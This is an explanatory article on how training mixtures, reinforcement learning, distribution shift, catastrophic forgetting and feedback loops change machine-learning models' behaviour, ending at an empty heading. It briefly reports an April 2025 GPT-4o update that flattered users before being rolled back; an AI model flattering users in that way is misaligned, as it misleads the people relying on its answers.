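# How training data and deployment change an AI model's behaviour over time

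## Training data, deployment and the ways behaviour can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. Training adjusts the weights to fit a body of data, and most products then run the model without changing them.

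A model's behaviour is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible responses in each context. The context is all the text the model receives, including the user's request, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). If a model answers a certain greeting formally 78% of the time, that tendency is part of its behaviour. Behaviour is distinct from ability. The same model may write excellent casual prose when a user asks for it, and further training could greatly change how often it answers the greeting formally without affecting that skill.

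### From raw text to a released model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Starting from random weights, developers train the model to predict the next token in documents from an enormous collection. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective, which training pushes as high as it can:

J(θ) = average over documents x of Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

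Here θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the t-th token of a document. Training adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, and changes the weights to raise the total. The training mixture affects the average because a source that supplies 20% of the tokens supplies 20% of the terms in the sum.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports how much data was used to train the largest of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. They then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, in a phase that developers call mid-training. The training objective stayed the same, but the data included more long documents, reasoning,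 coding and records of AI agents at work.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes higher-scored responses more likely and lower-scored ones less likely. Scores can come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check such as running a piece of code. Unlike SFT, RL gives the model no example to copy, and the weights move towards whatever earns high scores.

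RL usually uses on-policy data, meaning responses produced by the current version of the model. For example, a model might write eight solutions to an arithmetic problem, a checker marks five of them correct, and the developer updates the model on all eight. Solutions from a textbook, a larger model or last month's version of the same model are off-policy.

The order of these steps varies. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty GPT-4o update, SFT comes before RL. The K2 Team used RL first, training five separate specialists in areas such as search and tool use. They then merged the specialists' weights into one model and finished with SFT to fill the remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats. All of that post-training took 13.3 days.

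*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring and updating after deployment as a separate stage of development, often carried out through further fine-tuning rather than a new pretraining run. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training, all under the same product name.

### Four routes to a change in behaviour

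An AI product's overall behaviour can change even when the model stays the same, because the requests it receives change. Suppose a model gets 2% of coding questions and 10% of legal questions wrong. If 90% of its questions are about coding and the rest are legal, its overall error rate is 2.8%. If half become legal, the rate rises to 6%, although the model is as accurate as before on each type of question. The requests a model receives, with their frequencies, form its deployment distribution, and a difference between the training data and what the model later receives is called a distribution shift. Such shifts can happen quickly. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

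The more obvious way for a model's behaviour to change is through a new version. When the developer trains on new data, the weights change, and this may alter any of the model's behaviour, including its responses to requests unrelated to that data. In bad cases, the model sharply loses earlier abilities or habits, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If the new data includes the old model's replies or users' reactions to them, the old version's behaviour influences the new one's, creating a feedback loop.

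Weights can also change while the model is in use, though this remains unusual. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that in an ordinary chat product, telling the model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. But in March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a cycle for its Composer model that turns billions of tokens of user interaction into reward signals, updates the weights, tests the result and deploys it in about five hours. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* (2026) describes a Princeton research system in which a separate component trains the model on the user's reaction to one answer while the model responds to the next request.

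The remaining way to change a model's behaviour is to change its context and leave the weights alone. A long conversation does this, and so does a memory feature that inserts notes from earlier sessions. Developers do it on purpose through the system prompt. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 turned out to flatter users, OpenAI first edited the system prompt and then restored the older weights, which took about another day. Some people expect context to play a much larger role. An essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), sets out the optimists' case that a model might fit six months of on-the-job experience into its context window and learn from it without ever needing new weights.

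Strictly speaking, a model's behaviour changes only when its weights are updated, either between versions or during use. Apparent changes with other causes can look the same to a user.

### What a training mixture does

Imagine two sources of training data. In source A 90% of replies are formal, in source B 30%, and nothing in the prompt gives away which source it came from. With a mix of 80% A and 20% B, the share of formal replies in the data is

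0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

With a 50/50 mix, the formal share of replies in the data is 0.60. An ideal learner, one that reaches the best possible value of the training objective, gives formal replies at exactly the same rate as the data. Let f be the formal share in the data and q the probability the model gives to a formal reply. The average score per example is f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q), and setting its slope to zero gives q = f. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the loss reaches its minimum only when the model's predictions equal the conditional probabilities in the data, for every context that occurs there.

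The distance between the two resulting models has a standard measure, KL divergence. Take replies from model P, ask of each how many times likelier P makes it than model Q does, and average the logarithms of those ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

If the new model is formal 60% of the time and the old one 78%, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.60/0.78) + 0.4 log(0.40/0.22), or about 0.082 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the models are identical. Swapping the two models gives about 0.073, so the direction matters. If P sometimes gives a reply to which Q assigns no probability, the divergence is infinite.

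*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether real networks average like this. It used small models and mathematics problems that appeared in the training data exactly twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. A model that only reproduced frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. The largest of the main models, with 86 million weights, put 48.8% on it when the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, and 59.0% when the errors were random. Averaging is therefore a good first guess, but a network can depart from it depending on what the competing data looks like.

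Prompts usually carry some hint of their source, which shifts the average toward that source. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) writes the ideal prediction as a weighted sum, P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x), where c is the hidden source or concept behind the prompt x. Suppose half of the prompts in source A open with "Dear Sir", against one in twenty in B, and the phrase has no other bearing on the reply. Under the 80/20 mix, a "Dear Sir" prompt comes from A with probability 0.40/0.41, about 98%, and the ideal model replies formally 88.5% of the time. Under the 50/50 mix it does so 84.5% of the time, a difference of four points, compared with 18 for an unmarked prompt.

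Riechers and colleagues observed this in a network trained on a toy corpus where half the sequences were about a Mr. Dursley and half about a Mr. Wonka. The network was unsure which name would follow "Mr." until one of them had appeared, and highly confident afterwards. Developers can also supply the hint themselves. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it during training, after which an address in the prompt steers the model's replies. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that in experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with such labels were worse at inferring the source from a short prompt than models trained without them, and about as good when the prompt was long.

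### Why task frequency should not matter to an ideal learner

Now suppose every prompt from A is recognisably a legal letter and every prompt from B is recognisably a text message between friends. Given the prompt, the probability of each source is then one or zero, so the 80 and the 20 drop out of the sum. The ideal learner is formal 90% of the time for letters and 30% of the time for messages, and changing how often each appears in training doesn't change these rates as long as both still appear.

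Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, where the inputs change in frequency but the right answer to each stays the same. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace the key result to Shimodaira's work in 2000. Given enough data, input frequencies don't affect what a model learns if it is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, but they do if it isn't. For example, the best straight-line fit to the curve y = x² has a slope of 1 when the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 5 when they are spread evenly from 2 to 3. A line can't match the whole curve, and where it is wrong depends on the input frequencies. A quadratic fits both ranges with the same curve.

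Like the quadratic, a neural network can end up largely unaffected by how its training examples are weighted. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on cats and dogs while making one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weighting mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear effect on how many test images the network labelled as dogs. Restricting the network by penalising large parameters brought back some of the effect. The result applies less clearly to language models, which typically see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times and so are closer to the early phase, where weighting still mattered.

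### Why real networks depart from the ideal

How closely trained networks match the ideal learner is an empirical question. If they match it closely, a developer can double the amount of code in the training mixture without changing how the model talks to a grieving user. Otherwise, any added data could change any of the model's other behaviour. There are good reasons to expect the match to be imperfect.

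The ideal learner works like a table with a separate entry for each context. But a network uses the same weights to write legal letters and text messages, so a training step on one slightly changes how it writes the other. If legal letters then disappear from the data, there are no examples to correct the changes in how the network writes them.

A model's capacity is also finite. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed two clearly distinct sources, invented biographies and ordinary web text. Models with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing from the biographies when these made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The researchers' explanation is that a small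 model uses its limited capacity where it reduces the total loss most, so it doesn't learn from a source below some critical share. That share falls as models grow, so the result is less alarming for large models, but it shows that frequency alone can determine what a model does.

The training objective has no term for a prompt that never occurs in the data, so two networks with identical training scores can respond to it quite differently. Such prompts can be simple. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, point out that a list of worked examples, each pairing a famous person with a nationality, is improbable as ordinary text, because biographies go on to the person's occupation rather than to another person.

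Training on rewards pushes a model towards the highest-scoring replies rather than towards the frequencies in its training data. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are formal at the start, and the reward is 0.6 for a formal reply and 0.5 for a casual one. The model gets the highest average reward by always being formal, however slight the preference for formality. Developers often limit this shift by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, formal replies rise from 60% to about 80%; with β = 0.01, they rise to more than 99.9%.

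## 1989 to 2021: networks that forget and fixed models that age

Because a network uses the same weights for everything it does, training it on new material can damage what it learned before. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen measured how severe this damage could be and called it catastrophic interference, also known as catastrophic forgetting. They wanted to know whether neural networks could model human memory, so they chose simple addition, a task that children learn in stages.

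### A network that lost its sums

The network in Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit of a problem switched on three neighbouring input units out of twelve, and digits close in value shared some of them. So 1+5 and 2+5 each switched on seven input units, including one for the plus sign, and had six in common.

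McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the "ones", the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos". After one pass through the twos, the network got 57% of the ones right, and after two passes 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, reports that this fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten and zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes fixed the problem.

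People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. After the same amount of practice on the new pairs, people could still recall about half of the old ones, but the network got almost none right.

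Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the addition network and saw the same collapse, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes through the twos. But when they retrained the network on a mix of ones and new "threes", its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and 97.5% in five. It also relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, so its weights must still have held something useful about the ones, and its behaviour had changed more than its ability. French notes that later work found cases of forgetting without such a quick recovery.

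### Why new training undoes old training

A network with just two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose task A needs θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and task B needs θ₁ = 0, and measure the errors as

A: (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)²  B: θ₁²

The network starts at (1, 1), which solves A perfectly. Training on B alone lowers θ₁ to 0 but leaves θ₂ at 1, because B's error doesn't depend on θ₂. The network ends at (0, 1), which solves B but no longer solves A, because the weights now add up to 1 instead of 2.

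If the developer trains on both errors at once, the weights move from (1, 1) to (0, 2), which satisfies both tasks. The network had room for both, but it forgot A because nothing in B's error pushes θ₂ up to compensate for the fall in θ₁. Real networks have many more weights, but they forget for the same reason.

Freezing both weights would protect A perfectly, but then the network could never learn B. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system must change enough to take in new information, but not so much that it loses the old. A lookup table is completely stable, since adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it can't handle an input that isn't stored in it. Neural networks can handle new inputs because similar inputs share weights, but this sharing also causes the interference. In the 1990s, several researchers reduced forgetting by making each input activate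 only a few hidden units, so that different inputs overlapped less. According to French, this made the networks perform worse on new examples.

In 1993, McRae and Hetherington found that networks first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain could learn further items from it without catastrophic interference. The new items resembled what the networks had already learned, so learning them required little change to the networks. Pretraining gives language models a similar advantage, although they still forget when later training differs enough from what came before.

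### Replay

The most direct remedy, called replay or rehearsal, is to keep some of the old data in the new training. In the two-weight example, this means adding A's error to B's. Even a 1% weight on A, with 99% on B, is enough to keep the lowest total error at (0, 2), though training takes longer to get there.

Task A's share of the data matters more when the tasks conflict. If B needed θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, no weights could satisfy both tasks, and the best compromise would be θ₁ + θ₂ = 2w, where w is A's share. Replay can therefore preserve an old habit completely when some weights satisfy both tasks, but otherwise it preserves the habit only in proportion to its share of the data.

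Hetherington and Seidenberg tried a schedule closer to a classroom's, in which new problems come in gradually and old problems fade out. They trained the network on the ones problems for four stages, adding twos, threes and fours along the way, and dropped the ones in the fifth. After 35 passes and 2,730 trials without any ones, the network still got 91% of them right. They concluded that McCloskey and Cohen's strict blocks of problems were an unrealistic model of how children learn. AI developers choose the order of their training data, so they can use a modest overlap between old and new material to greatly reduce forgetting.

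Replay requires access to the old data, which the developer may have deleted or never owned. To avoid this requirement, Anthony Robins proposed in 1995 that random inputs be fed through the old network before the new training starts. The inputs and the network's outputs form made-up examples, or "pseudopatterns", which are then mixed with the new data. They preserve roughly what the old network computed without revealing the data it learned from. French reports that pseudopatterns reduce forgetting substantially, but less than the original data would.

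### Elastic weight consolidation

In Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, researchers mostly at DeepMind objected that replay needs a store of data that grows with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. While learning task B, the network minimises

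L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value that weight i had after learning task A. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring. Fᵢ sets the spring's stiffness, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of the error on A. It is therefore large when a small change in the weight would hurt performance on A badly, while weights that hardly matter to A can move freely.

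The formula can be justified using Bayes' rule. The probability distribution over weights given task A's data contains everything the data reveals about them. Once the developer has this distribution, they no longer need the data. The exact distribution is too complicated to calculate, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on θ*_A, treating each weight separately. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the squared penalty.

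The two-weight example shows when this works. Suppose the network learns B first and is at (0, 1). Training on A alone would then raise both weights equally, to (0.5, 1.5), and break B. With EWC, θ₁ has a stiff spring and θ₂ has none, because B depends only on θ₁. The weights therefore go to (0, 2), which solves both tasks. In the original order, A is learned first and depends equally on both weights, so both springs are equally stiff. With λ = 1, the network stops at (0.5, 1), which solves neither task. A would still be solved if θ₁ fell and θ₂ rose by the same amount, but a penalty that treats each weight separately can't represent that.

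Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way, so the task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. With ordinary training, accuracy on the old tasks fell sharply. Penalising changes to all the weights equally protected the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one. EWC learned new tasks while protecting the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly over a long series of tasks.

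They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, switching between games. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so a perfect total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agents could never play more than one game at a time. With EWC, they learned several games but still scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The agents also had a few weights reserved for each game and stored recent play from each one, so they still used some replay.

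Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the basic finding in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They tested EWC on shuffled and rotated digits and found that it clearly reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

### How the data can change around a fixed model

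A developer can avoid forgetting by never updating the model, but its results may still get worse if the data changes. Statisticians classify shifts in the data by which probabilities change. In the notation used here, x is an input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y is the correct output, such as the diagnosis.

Covariate shift, as in the earlier example of legal letters and text messages, changes only how common each input is:

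P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x)

In label shift, the answers change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y)

For example, suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. In summer, when 2% of patients have flu, a patient with a cough has a 14% chance of having flu. In winter, when 20% have flu, the chance is 67%. A model trained on summer patients would miss many winter cases, even though the symptoms of flu are the same.

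In concept shift, the relationship between input and answer itself changes:

P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x)

The flu example also meets this definition, but the change there comes entirely from a change in how common flu is. The term usually refers to deeper changes, as when a hospital redefines a diagnosis and the same patient now gets a different label. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note in *WILDS* that many shifts in medicine are of this type. Real shifts are often mixtures. For example, a chatbot's users may start asking about different subjects while the right answers to some old questions also change.

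### Correcting for a new mix of inputs

As with the coding and legal questions earlier, a new mix of requests can lower the accuracy of an unchanged model. If a model is 90% accurate on type A and 60% on type B, and type A's share of requests falls from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy falls from 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72%. A new mix can also make a worse model look better. If a new version is two points less accurate on both types, but 95% of requests are now type A, its overall accuracy is 86.5%, higher than the original 84%. A developer can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether a model has changed, so it helps to track each type separately.

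If the developer knows the new mix, importance weighting can correct for it. Each old example counts in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the example, type A gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and type B a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Weighting the old test results this way gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.6 = 72%, so the developer can predict the drop without labelling any new examples. The developer can also use the weights in the training objective, although Byrd and Lipton found that the weights had little lasting effect on flexible networks trained for a long time.

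Importance weighting works only if every input that occurs in the new data had some chance of occurring in the old data, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. A developer with no examples of legal questions has nothing to reweight when users start asking them. Having very few examples is nearly as bad. If a type of request made up 0.1% of 10,000 old examples and is now half of all requests, those ten examples each get a weight of 500, and by a standard formula the reweighted dataset is only as informative as about 40 ordinary examples. Weighting by inputs also can't repair concept shift, because the labels on the old examples are now wrong.

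### How much accuracy do models lose?

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues led from Stanford, is a collection of ten datasets for measuring the effect of shifts that occur in practice. WILDS treats each dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. In some datasets, the test data comes from domains that were absent in training. In others, the same domains appear in different proportions, and the main score is for the group on which the model does worst. The table gives six of the WILDS results for ordinary training.

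| Task | Shift | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying animals in photos | New cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
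| Rating product reviews | New users, bottom tenth instead of the average | Accuracy | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Completing code | New software projects | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

These drops are large partly because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where shifts seriously hurt performance and left out others where they did little harm, such as product reviews from different years and categories. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can badly hurt performance, but not how often they do.

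A model may also do worse in a new place simply because the task is harder there, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a shift. Wheat plants, for example, are harder to count where they grow close together. To check this for the satellite images, the researchers trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the later years. It reached 48.6% on the same test, so the task was learnable and the shift explains the gap. They did a similar check on police stops in New York, where predictions of who was carrying a weapon were much less accurate for some racial groups. Training specifically on those groups didn't help, so a shift in the data wasn't the cause.

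Three methods designed to make models robust to shifts mostly failed. On the tumour slides, they scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, against 70.3% for ordinary training. The exception was toxic comments, where a method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. This fits the point about overlap, because the minority groups were already in the training data and only needed more weight, while reweighting could not supply images from a hospital missing from the training data.

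### The study behind the 91% figure

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) followed 128 combinations of model type and dataset over time and reported that performance degraded in 91% of them. They tested four common types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) on each of 32 datasets, covering the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They chose data without sudden jumps, and only used models that initially explained about 70% to 90% of the variation in what they were predicting.

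For each simulated deployment, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from dT days later. They ran 20,000 such simulations and tracked the relative error

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the average squared error of the predictions. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new.

The paper gives no numerical threshold for the 91%. It counts several patterns as degradation, including a slow rise in error, a sudden rise after a long stable period, and a widening gap between the model's best and worst results. In a separate analysis, the researchers count a model as accurate while E is below 2, but they don't apply that limit to the 91%. How serious a doubling of error is depends on how accurate the model was at first. If the outcomes vary as much as before, a model that initially explained 90% of the variation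 still explains 80% after its error doubles, while one that started at 70% explains only 40%. The 91% therefore means that some decline was common in these tests, not that nearly all the models became useless.

On the same weather data, a neural network made accurate predictions for about a year before its errors grew sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. When the researchers trained the neural network on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

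A fixed model gives the same output for the same input every day, so its expected error can change only if the inputs, the outcomes or the relationship between them change. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Their results do support the claim that the choice of model determines how much harm a given drift does. A random forest, for instance, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one it trained on. If the price keeps climbing, the forest's errors will grow, even without an abrupt change. A linear model can at least continue the trend. Because the harm depends on the model, the 91% figure doesn't carry over to large language models, which have different tasks and far broader training data.

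Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but the researchers say its risks include catastrophic forgetting and the cost of obtaining fresh, correctly labelled data. They report that high-risk industries such as healthcare have generally preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

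## From 2018: models that change the data they are next trained on

Outside changes, such as a new hospital or a change of season, can alter a model's data. A model can also alter its own data, because people act on its predictions and the developer trains the next version on the results. In predictive policing, this feedback loop can run out of control even when every crime record is accurate.

### Patrols that follow the records

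PredPol, a program that police used in Los Angeles and other US cities, estimated the crime in each area from the incidents recorded there. Departments sent officers to the areas with the highest estimates, the officers recorded the crimes they found, and those records went into the next estimates. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol on drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, out of proportion to the true crime rates.

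*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2018, uses an urn model to explain why. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B, and the share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of crime. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only officer to the area it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Crimes in the other area add no balls, because no officer is there to see them.

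Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so each should get half the patrols. The urn instead settles on a random split, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. Once nine balls in ten are red, the officer spends 90% of days in A and finds nine times as much crime there as in the other area, so the new records seem to confirm the estimate.

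If the crime rates differ at all, one area ends up with every patrol. With crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of patrols, but its share goes to 100%. This happens because the number of balls of each colour grows in proportion to how many there already are, and B's grows at a higher rate.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with figures for the two Oakland areas that had the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Residents' crime reports can reduce this effect because they don't depend on where the police are. If these reports and officers' own discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols.

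The proposed remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the developer discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. Crimes in the two areas are then equally likely to be counted (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B), so the urn converges to the true ratio of crime between them. The same filter worked on PredPol's input in simulation, although the predictions remained noisy. However, the analysis assumes that recorded crime follows true crime and that patrols don't deter anyone. If residents of one area are less willing to call the police, the filter can't correct for the missing reports.

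*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports similar concentration in Baltimore, but not the specific bias against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hotspot policing, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. The feedback loop is therefore a general risk, but which groups it harms depends on the city's data.

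### When the prediction changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect only which crimes are recorded. In other cases, a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the outcome less likely, as when a hospital arranges extra care for a patient it expects to be readmitted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a general theory of such cases.

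Economists had worried about the problem for decades. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that an accurate public forecast is still possible if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 100%, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal at some point, and there the forecast equals the outcome.

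Perdomo and colleagues describe the response with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Repeated retraining then means fitting each model to the data that the last one produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t))

Here ℓ is the loss, or error, on one example. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce.

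A version of their coin-flip example shows the difference. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. If the bank predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. Each percentage point the bank adds to a group's prediction raises that group's default rate by a quarter of a point, and each point it subtracts lowers the rate by the same amount. After the first retraining, the bank predicts 70% for the risky group, and 75% default. After the second, it predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at about 76.7%.

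The optimal model predicts 90% for the risky group, of whom 80% then default, and 10% for the safe group, of whom 20% default. Its predictions are off by ten points, but its average squared error is 0.170, against 0.179 for the stable model, because it pushes people's outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" here means only that the prediction error is as low as possible, but a bank might well prefer fewer defaults among its risky customers. The researchers compare stable points to echo chambers, since the developer of a stable model never finds a reason to change it in the data it produces.

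### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the weights move by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance that data points must travel to turn the old distribution into the new one.
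- γ is the curvature of the loss. The loss must be bowl-shaped, and its slope must change by at least γ for each unit that the weights move.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β.

The proof bounds how much a change in the weights can shift the result of the next retraining. Moving the weights by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then shifts by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before and multiplies its distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, ε is 0.25 and β and γ are both 2, so each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter.

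Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the only stable point has the highest loss of any model, when each is measured on the data it produces. This can happen when ε is between half the limit and the full limit, where retraining converges to that point.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions isn't met. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 whenever it is higher. A model that predicts 0 produces ones, so the next model predicts 1 and produces zeros, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Real decisions often have such cut-offs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students with predicted scores below a cut-off get extra help,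 and the chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. The theorem also doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their loss isn't shaped like a single bowl.

Better algorithms can't fully solve the problem of strong feedback. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many players and mixed interests. No known algorithm does that efficiently.

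Farina and Perdomo avoid this by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They start from any learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among the models it produces along the way is then stable, however people respond. In the cut-off example, a developer could predict 0.5 half the time and slightly above 0.5 the other half. Half the outcomes would be ones and half zeros, and no fixed prediction would do better on that data. Every prediction would still miss by about 0.5, so a random choice of models can be stable in this sense without being accurate.

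Trying out many models also takes a long time, since a large platform might release only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), by the same researchers, presents a method that needs far fewer releases to reach high precision, but the number still grows with the number of weights. The method could suit a small credit-scoring model but is unlikely to suit a network with billions of weights.

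### Strong feedback and stable signals

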